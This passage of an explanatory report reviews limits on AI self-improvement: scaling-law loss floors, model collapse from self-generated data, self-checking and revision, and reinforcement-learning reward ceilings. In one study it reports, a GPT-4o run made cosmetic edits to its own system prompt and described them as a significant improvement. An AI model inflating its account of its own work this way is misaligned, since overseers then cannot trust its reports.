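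An error in E can easily go unnoticed because E isn't needed for the formula's main use, which is deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation, in which E disappears when one differentiates the loss to find the best division.

### How uncertain a fitted floor is

Any estimate of E extrapolates from finite models to an infinite one. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that curves that fit the data about equally well can extrapolate very differently. On artificial data, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the best possible, but at 300 times the scale of the data, their estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of about 75. On four sets of published training runs, estimates from curves that fitted at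 least as well as the standard method's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146.

The floor is hard to estimate because a steep approach to a high floor looks much like a gradual approach to a low one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. A good fit to past runs is therefore only weak support for a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described the original data well, but its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computation widened.

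*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to an estimated floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. The best of these models, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638, about 7.5% above that floor, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682. Kaplan's floor of 1.7 nats per token is equivalent to 0.57 bits per character, since his tokens averaged 4.3 characters. An English character is usually one byte, so the two floors are close, although they refer to different texts.

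### Which text, and how much context

The floor depends on the text being predicted. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted the formula to results on C4, a large collection of web pages, and estimated E, the floor, at about 1.87. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats E as a property of the data and the prediction objective, so two network designs with the same objective should share it. If researchers fit a separate floor for each design, the difference may only reflect the range of sizes they tested, as did the apparent difference between the floors of the optimizers Muon and AdamW.

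The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. The estimate of 0.593 bits per byte is for a context of 512 bytes, less than a hundred words. With a whole book as context, the names and plot would be easier to predict, so the floor would be lower.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use this dependence on context to derive a scaling law. They assume that H_n, the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, exceeds its limit H_∞ by an amount that shrinks as n^(−γ). Measurements with trained models gave γ = 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. At these rates, ten times as much context removes 53% of the excess entropy in the stories and 46% in the articles.

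But a model can use distant context only if it has seen enough text to learn how distant words are related. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−κ). If someone measures that correlation on P tokens of text, random noise shrinks as P^(−1/2). The correlation stands out from the noise up to a distance of about P^(1/(2κ)), and substituting this distance for n gives

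L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ))

Both numbers in the exponent are properties of the text rather than the network, which may be why changing the optimiser seems to leave the exponent almost unchanged. The predicted slopes agreed well with those of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch on the two collections. The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns everything within the distance it can use, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. The two collections are also small, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to the data used to train frontier models.

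Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a different scaling law. The loss is the floor plus the larger of the size term and the data term, so only the scarcer resource affects it. The Chinchilla sum is a special case in which the two terms are balanced. In both derivations, the floor is the entropy of the next token given the context.

Entropy in this sense does not depend on how hard a prediction is to compute. Suppose a text gives the product of two large primes and then the primes in ascending order. The product determines the primes, so they add nothing to the entropy, but a model would have to factor the product to predict them with certainty. The entropy floor also does not limit what a system can find out by other means. Someone who has measured a sample's melting point can easily predict a sentence that reports it, even if the value is hard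 to predict from the preceding words.

### More computation on the same text

Developers may run out of new text before they run out of computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pre-training computation quadruples. They asked how good a model one could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They used only 200 million tokens, which let them train models far larger than usual for so little data.

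The usual approach is to go over the text several times and enlarge the network. Eventually both make the loss worse because the network overfits, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues prevented this with weight decay up to about 30 times the standard strength. The loss then fell steadily with size, and with N in billions of parameters they fitted

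L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Because the loss keeps falling as models grow, no single training run shows the lowest loss a method can reach. The researchers therefore compared methods by their asymptotes, the losses that the fitted curves approach as model size increases without limit. They also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points.

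| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Repetition and larger networks, standard weight decay | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one network of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of networks with 300 million parameters | 3.34, or 3.27 after retuning |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An asymptote is the limit of a training method, and a better method can have a lower one. With 200 million tokens of text, an ensemble of three small networks beat the asymptote of 3.43. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure rests on several layers of extrapolation, but an actual ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited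 text. In that extrapolation, their three main recipes approached similar losses, between 1.89 and 1.96, as expected if each would end at the entropy of the text.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that the loss from an earlier recipe for training on limited data can rise as computation increases. On 100 million tokens, that recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. They lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same computation, and below 3.20 with ten times as much, by adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the network's size and the number of passes over the text, and by adding ensembles.

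An AI system doing research could also look for such methods, to get more out of the text it already has. The gain would be useful but limited. If a fivefold saving in data held at Chinchilla's scale, the data term in the original formula would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 nats. A model could also train on text it writes itself, though this has its own problems.

### From loss to ability

Even if the best models are already within 10% of the floor, they may still have much to learn, as a thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows. Adding random tokens to the text raises the loss and the floor by the same amount without changing what the model has learned. In the Chinchilla example, the distance to the floor is 13% of the loss. Noise that added 2 nats to the average loss would reduce that share to 6%.

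Rare failures also have little effect on the average loss. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, a correct token that the model gave a probability of 1/100 adds 0.0046 nats to the average. The larger model in the example is 0.12 nats above its floor, which could come from about 27 such tokens in every thousand, all of which a perfect predictor would have predicted with certainty. A few of these tokens could determine whether a proof is correct.

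Models with the same loss can also have different abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training, plotting each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially, while changing the network design, size or optimiser settings made little difference. Better-chosen data can therefore improve test results even if the loss on general text stays the same.

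The gap between small gains in accuracy and large gains in ability is widest on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability p^t, and the length of task that it completes with probability s is

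H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps in a task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can manage. Raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets it manage tasks ten times as long, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. If METR's time horizon followed this pattern, its doubling every 3.6 months would mean that error rates were halving at the same pace.

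Real models don't quite meet the assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy per step declined as it went on, partly because errors in its earlier answers made new ones more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, so a constant p is a better approximation for them.

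In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the formula, these results correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference too small to show up on an ordinary test. The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. No general formula converts a loss in nats into accuracy per step, either. But the calculation shows that ability can keep growing after a score has nearly saturated, as long as errors keep getting rarer.

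### Errors that no model can remove

Errors may not keep getting rarer, though. If 0.5% of steps go wrong however good the model is, a task that it completes half the time can't be longer than 138 steps. Majumdar argues that many tasks do have errors that scaling cannot remove. Let X be what the model sees and Y the output that the user wants. The reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the input removes. A model cannot add information about Y that X lacks, so a larger network or more training leaves the ceiling where it is.

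Majumdar divides the shortfall into a resolvable part and a subjective part. The resolvable part comes from missing information that someone could supply. For example, suppose people ask for a program that sorts a list but don't specify the order, and half want ascending and half descending. A model can satisfy at most half of them by guessing, but it can satisfy all of them by asking. The subjective part is permanent, because some requests, such as for a poem, have no single right answer. Formal proofs and fully specified code have neither kind of shortfall, so their ceiling is 1.

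As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the best models have similar scores. Those scores are close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. This pattern fits the theory, but the scores could also be similar because the models were trained in similar ways or because the grading is unreliable.

A more basic difficulty is that R* measures how well the input determines one particular output. For code, Majumdar accepts that many different programs meet the same specification and counts them all as correct. Prose is much the same. A novelist who can't guess the next line of someone else's story may still write a better one, so failure at the task isn't unavoidable just because the text is unpredictable.

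Mistakes also matter less when something catches them in time. If a test suite finds nine out of ten errors and the model fixes those, an error rate of 0.5% per step falls to 0.05%, and the limit rises from 138 steps to almost 1,400. In AI research, much of the missing information is resolvable in Majumdar's sense. Researchers cannot tell from a new optimiser's description how much faster it will train a large model, but they can find out by spending computation and time on a training run.

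## Whether training on self-generated data adds anything

A language model can produce text far faster than people can write it, so a system that learned from its own output would never run out of training data. In the simplest version, a model trains only on text it has produced itself. With unlimited text and an exact fit, this closed loop leaves the model unchanged. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the source of its training text. Here the source is the model itself, so training starts at the global minimum of its objective. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 where people choose it half the time, its own text will use "tea" there 80% of the time, and training on that text will preserve the error.

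### What finite samples do

Real training uses a finite sample, and then the loop drifts. Suppose someone draws n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², fits a new normal distribution to them, draws n numbers from the new one, and so on. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit, sets the new variance to the numbers' average squared distance from their own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds its expected value is

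σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With samples of n = 100, the expected variance falls to about 90% of its original value after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. The mean also drifts because nothing corrects it, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started. Larger samples only slow these changes. With n = 10,000, the expected variance takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 37%.

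Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up, while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others. With n = 100, a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds.

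Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which the data that one generation of models produces pollute the training data of the next. Rare things disappear first. If one text in a thousand mentions a certain bird, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that fits such a sample exactly will never mention the bird. The output of later generations may bear little resemblance to the original data. Sampling is the main source of error, but errors can also arise because a network can't represent the data or because its training procedure fits them badly.

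"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" tests the effect of repeated training on generated text by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model continued every 64-token passage of the training text, and each later generation was fine-tuned on the previous generation's continuations. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, from 115 to 34. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in generations that trained only on generated text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

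The prompts in this experiment came from real articles, which should slow the collapse. But the models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their output would have been less varied than the original text even without sampling error.

### Keeping the original data

New text on the internet adds to old text instead of replacing it, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared accumulation with replacement in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained a fresh model on either the new dataset alone (replacement) or all the data so far (accumulation). With replacement, test loss rose over successive rounds for every model. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell, although any fall may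 be due to longer training, since later models took more gradient steps on the larger dataset.

A model that generates molecular shapes behaved similarly over eight rounds. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The later faces still varied by gender but had lost details such as glasses.

Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Each model fits the outputs of earlier models, with fresh noise added in every round. Let c be the expected error of the first model, which sees only real data. If new data replace the old, every round adds another c. If data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they arrive, so their noise adds c/i². The error after n rounds is then

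c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < cπ²/6 ≈ 1.64c

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output.

| Rounds | New data replace old | Growing dataset, latest model's output only | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00c | 1.00c | 1.00c |
| 10 | 10c | about 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | about 5.2c | 1.63c |

Using more data slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if training keeps the old data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result beyond linear regression. Even then, the error never falls below its level after training on the real data alone, and the generated data can raise it by up to 64%.

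### How much outside data is enough

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these results. It concludes that mixing in real data does not generally eliminate collapse unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that, in theory, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* defines it as error that stays higher than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

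Both can be true at once, as the wandering mean illustrates. Suppose a share α of each round's data is real. The mean's error e then follows a rule that Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, also uses:

e_new = (1 − α)e + noise

The real data pull the mean back towards its true value, and the error settles where this pull balances the noise. With n = 100 and noise at its original level, the typical error settles at 0.71σ if 1% of the data are real, 0.23σ if 10% are, and 0.10σ if all of them are. A mix with 10% real data therefore stops the drift but leaves more than twice the error of real data alone.

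The share of real data can shrink towards zero without causing collapse if it shrinks slowly enough. Ignoring noise, each round multiplies what remains of the starting error by 1 − α, where α is the real share in that round. If α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, only 1% of the starting error remains after 99 rounds. If α falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the starting error never goes away. Accumulating data resemble the first case, because the real share is 1/n after n equal batches. *Position* (2025) makes the same point about the literature, that a fixed share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to avoid collapse.

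*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum likelihood training can avoid collapse even as the fraction of real data approaches zero, provided that the sample size grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of training rounds. Without those assumptions, models can collapse arbitrarily fast even when data accumulate across rounds, though the examples that show this are artificial.

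No single percentage of real data is safe for every system. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the sample among the factors that matter. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. The starting weights of each generation can also matter. *SIGMA* (2026) compared language models that restarted from the same base model each generation with models that continued from the previous generation's weights. In the models that continued, whole kinds of text began to disappear from the output around generation 20.

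### Zenil's argument

Zenil argues from results like these that a model cannot improve without bound by imitating itself. An exact fit changes nothing. With a finite sample of N outputs, the probability that two random outputs differ falls by an average factor of 1 − 1/N per round, the same factor as for the Gaussian variance. Nor can the loop recover facts that the model has lost. If P is the true distribution and Q_t is the model after t rounds, the data-processing inequality of information theory gives

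I(P; Q_{t+1}) ≤ I(P; Q_t)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about the other. The inequality applies because each model learns about the world only through the one before.

Outside data can be enough to prevent collapse even if its share shrinks to zero, as the example with α = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 shows. The current version of the paper includes this result, which corrects an earlier version's claim that collapse was inevitable in such cases.

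The inequality also limits only the information a model has, and a model may not yet be able to use all of it. For example, a model may have the product of two large primes, which determines the primes, without being able to compute them. Zenil accepts this and tested it by giving a search program the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences. The program considered longer and longer rules that could have generated them, and its predictions improved with more computation even though it received no more data. At the largest search budget, averaging over every rule that fitted predicted 75% of the next 64 bits correctly, compared with 54% for a small Transformer trained on the same 16 bits. The comparison with the Transformer favours the search, because the search chose from a list of 11,250 rules that included the right ones.

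A second experiment compares a closed loop with two that receive outside answers. Each starts with eight bits of a sequence and runs for 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the program adds the next bit predicted by the rule it currently favours. The other two loops receive the true value of one unknown bit each round, one at a random position and the other at the position that the leading candidate rules leave most uncertain.

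| Loop | Accuracy on 64 later bits | Sequences whose rule it found |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| Outside answer for a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| Outside answer for the most uncertain position | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three loops were perfectly consistent with the bits they had accepted, so a consistency test would not have revealed that the closed loop was learning almost nothing. The large difference in accuracy is less surprising, because the outside signal consisted of correct answers. Outside signals in AI research are usually noisier and cost more to obtain.

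Zenil limits the argument to closed loops and says that a loop with tools, tests, rewards or other feedback needs its own analysis. A model that times its code on a real computer or submits its proofs to a sound checker is not in a closed loop. AlphaZero is not in one either, because the rules of the game decide who wins even though the program plays both sides. The argument therefore leaves out much of what AI companies now do. It also does not support the claim in the paper's full title that artificial general intelligence is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, the construction of explicit, testable models of how things work. Zenil accepts that a Transformer that learned to build and test such models would meet the requirement.

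### Sharpening

Self-training can help even without an outside signal, because a model's average answer is often worse than its best one. This kind of training, called sharpening, moves probability onto good answers that the model already gives. One method is to ask the same question many times and train the model on its most common answer. A gentler method is to square each answer's probability and rescale the results to add up to 1.

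Suppose half the questions on a test are easier for a model and half are harder. On each easier question, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. On each harder question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and each of three other wrong answers 10% of the time.

| Rounds of squaring | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions | Right overall |
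|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 73% | 32% | 52% |
| 2 | 98% | 24% | 61% |
| 3 | 100% | 9% | 55% |
| Many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The score rises from 35% to 61% without any new information, then falls to 50% and stays there in further rounds. That is the share of questions on which the right answer was already the most common. Real models can also gain from their own answers. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models improved at reasoning by using solutions they had generated.

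Sharpening reduces variety, just as collapse does, and whether this is good depends on the objective. If a question has one right answer, most of the variety in a model's answers is error. But a model trained to predict what people write has to match the variety in their writing, so losing it raises the loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues observed this when they generated stories at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely tokens more strongly than squaring their probabilities does. When new data replaced old, the test loss rose faster than at a temperature of 1.

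### Checking an answer and producing one

A model that can recognise a good answer can do better than counting its answers. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trial division requires trying 22 primes before reaching 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that checks better than it produces can generate many answers, keep those that pass, and train on them.

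Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and when the model checks them, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 right and 24 wrong, so 43% of the accepted answers are right. If the model learns to produce answers in those proportions, the effect of another round depends on the checker's mistakes.

| Rounds of training | Right answers if the checker errs at random | Right answers if it always accepts the same wrong ones |
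|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% |

Suppose a model trains only on those of its own answers that it judges correct, and it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If its checking errors are random, each round of training triples the odds of a right answer, because 0.9/0.3 = 3. But if it accepts the same wrong answers every time, the first round removes all the other wrong answers, and further rounds remove none because every answer the model now produces passes its own check.

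A model that checks its own work is probably closer to the second case, because the same weights produce both the mistakes and the checks. Using a related model as the checker may not help enough. Zenil tested 26 language models on simple sequences of digits and measured how their predictions departed from a set of reference predictors. The departures had a correlation of 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. The result is exploratory, and part of the correlation may come from the method.

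A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so the proofs it accepts are more reliable than the model's unfiltered output unless every proof the model writes is already valid. The model must occasionally write a valid proof, or there will be nothing to train on. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards depends on signals like the checker's verdicts.

The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks the available feedback signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided judgment of its own output at the bottom, and finds that self-improvement is stronger with signals nearer the top. For the lower end of the ranking, it cites Huang and colleagues, who found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved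 fluency, style and terminology. It did less for faithfulness to the original, and pulled the text towards the revising model's own habits. Unaided correction helps somewhat when a model can check its output against explicit requirements, such as a length limit.

A model that can recognise a mistake can't always correct it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review evidence that the gains from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, level off after a few rounds. They also cite cases in which models failed to correct an error even when told where it was. A better checker would not have helped there, because the model could not produce the right answer.

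### Repeated revision

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) measured how quickly repeated revision stops adding anything new. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions in 144 sequences of ten revisions each. In half the sequences, the models had only their previous answer to work from, while in the other half they also received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, at the third revision.

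Without the check, the amount of text changed per revision, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two revisions to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. With the check, the amount of change rose 28%, from 0.148 just before it to 0.190 just after.

The accuracy result is more informative than the amount of change, because a model that already has the right answer should stop rewriting it, and DeVilling's instruction not to add new information would also discourage changes. The rebound shows that the models responded to the check, but not that their answers improved. All three were also inexpensive 2024 models, well behind current ones.

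Stroganov's November 2026 study gave stronger models more freedom. Six models could rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov ran each model three times with no assigned goal, three times with instructions to make itself happier, and three times with instructions to make itself better, for 54 runs in all. The weights never changed, so the models were altering less than agents that rewrite their own code do.

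Stroganov calls a run convergent if the model declared itself finished, whether or not it had reached an optimum. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within three versions, after finding no further faults in their own tests. Grok-4 did so in six of nine runs, GPT-5.1 in four, Gemini 3 Pro in two and GPT-4o in one. Most of the other runs ended at a limit of 20 versions. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and the model still had not declared itself finished. Between versions 49 and 50, it kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the change as a significant improvement.

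To test whether the changes helped, Stroganov sampled some of them from the runs with instructions to improve. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then compared the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. It compared them in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

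| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first change, which replaced an empty prompt with a written one. They made only six later changes in total, of which two improved the results, two made them worse, and two produced no consistent verdict. Across all five models, the first prompt beat an empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge repeatedly preferred the shorter, more focused answers that the old prompts produced.

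The samples are small, and each model judged its own work. GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. Its edits may have made no difference to quality, or it may have been unable to detect the difference. The first explanation fits the cosmetic edits, but confirming it would require an outside judge.

Stroganov also searched 631 of the models' notes and found none that considered whether a better answer might be due to chance. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that tests each prompt only once will sometimes adopt a worse prompt. Repeating each test would reduce that problem, but it would not correct a mistaken preference that the model has both when it writes and when it judges.

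## Whether reinforcement learning runs into a reward ceiling

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from outside the model, usually from a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker, rather than from the model's judgement of its own work. If the reward is 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing, the average reward is the success rate, which can't exceed 100%.

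### Capped scores

Suppose a model starts at 60% and every round of training raises its score. All the gains together can't exceed 40 percentage points, so at most 40 rounds can add a full point each, and the gains must shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, state this for any quality score with a maximum of 1. If V₀ is the starting score and η_t the gain in round t, then

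η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

The proof depends only on the cap, not on how the system learns, so the gains must shrink even if the system's ability grows without limit. For example, suppose ability rises by one unit every round and the chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

| Ability | Score on tasks of difficulty 0 | Score on tasks of difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
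| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Over these five rounds, the gain per round falls from 23 points to 1 on the easier test and rises from 1 point to 23 on the harder one. Anyone who used only the easier test would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

Real data have the same ambiguity. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues and found that the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. But the issues still unsolved in later rounds were also fewer and harder. In 401 development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next, as it did for programmers before AI tools existed. The researchers therefore don't claim to know why the agents level off. They argue that gains can continue only if the set of changes an agent can reach keeps growing, for instance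 because the agent writes itself better tools. Even then, they argue, a model with frozen weights eventually reaches a limit. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

### Fitted ceilings

Most training runs level off well below 100%, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict where. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of computation C by an S-shaped curve:

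R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so any computation beyond that can add only the last 1%.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and extrapolated it to 100,000. The results closely matched the prediction. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in A at about 0.02.

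With more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments in all, they could also compare ways of training.

| Change to the training | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Room for answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
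| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Sending new weights to the answer generators at once | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | Little difference |

In the experiment in the first row, Khatri and colleagues used one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Doing the last step of that calculation in 32-bit arithmetic reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling by nine points. So the old ceiling came from rounding errors, and the model was capable of learning more.

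The effect of one design choice also depends on the others. After combining the best options into one recipe, Khatri and colleagues removed them one at a time. Most of the runs had similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. The arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. A fitted value of A is therefore the limit for a particular model, set of problems and recipe, all of which an AI system doing research could change.

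It can also be hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling is nearby. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps, the two fitted about equally well. By step 350, the scores of a model trained on mathematics had stayed closer to the straight line, while those of a model trained on mathematics and code had bent towards a plateau, as the S-curve predicts. The straight line must eventually fail because scores can't exceed 100%, but the first 200 steps did not show when.

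### Using up variety

One explanation for the plateau is that the model stops trying anything different. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the entropy H of the model's next token, averaged over its answers. H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it is certain of every token. They found that the score R followed

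R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the training data. As entropy falls, the score rises, but at H = 0 there is none left to lose, and the score is b − a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, reducing H from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 33% to 44%, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0 raises it only to 50%.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. On average, the models made 76% of their gains and lost 73% of their entropy in the first twelfth of training. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

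Entropy, the variety in the model's token choices, falls because of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. When a token the model already favours leads to a better-than-average reward, training makes that token even more likely, which lowers entropy. Entropy rises when a rare token leads to such a reward, but favoured tokens account for more of the reward during most of training, so entropy keeps falling.

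This mechanism suggests limiting the updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. Cui and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. According to verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the training software they used, these raised the average score by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion, compared with the standard algorithm GRPO. The predicted ceiling therefore applies only without such interventions. Cui and colleagues don't regard it as an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning, and they note that other researchers have seen different entropy patterns.

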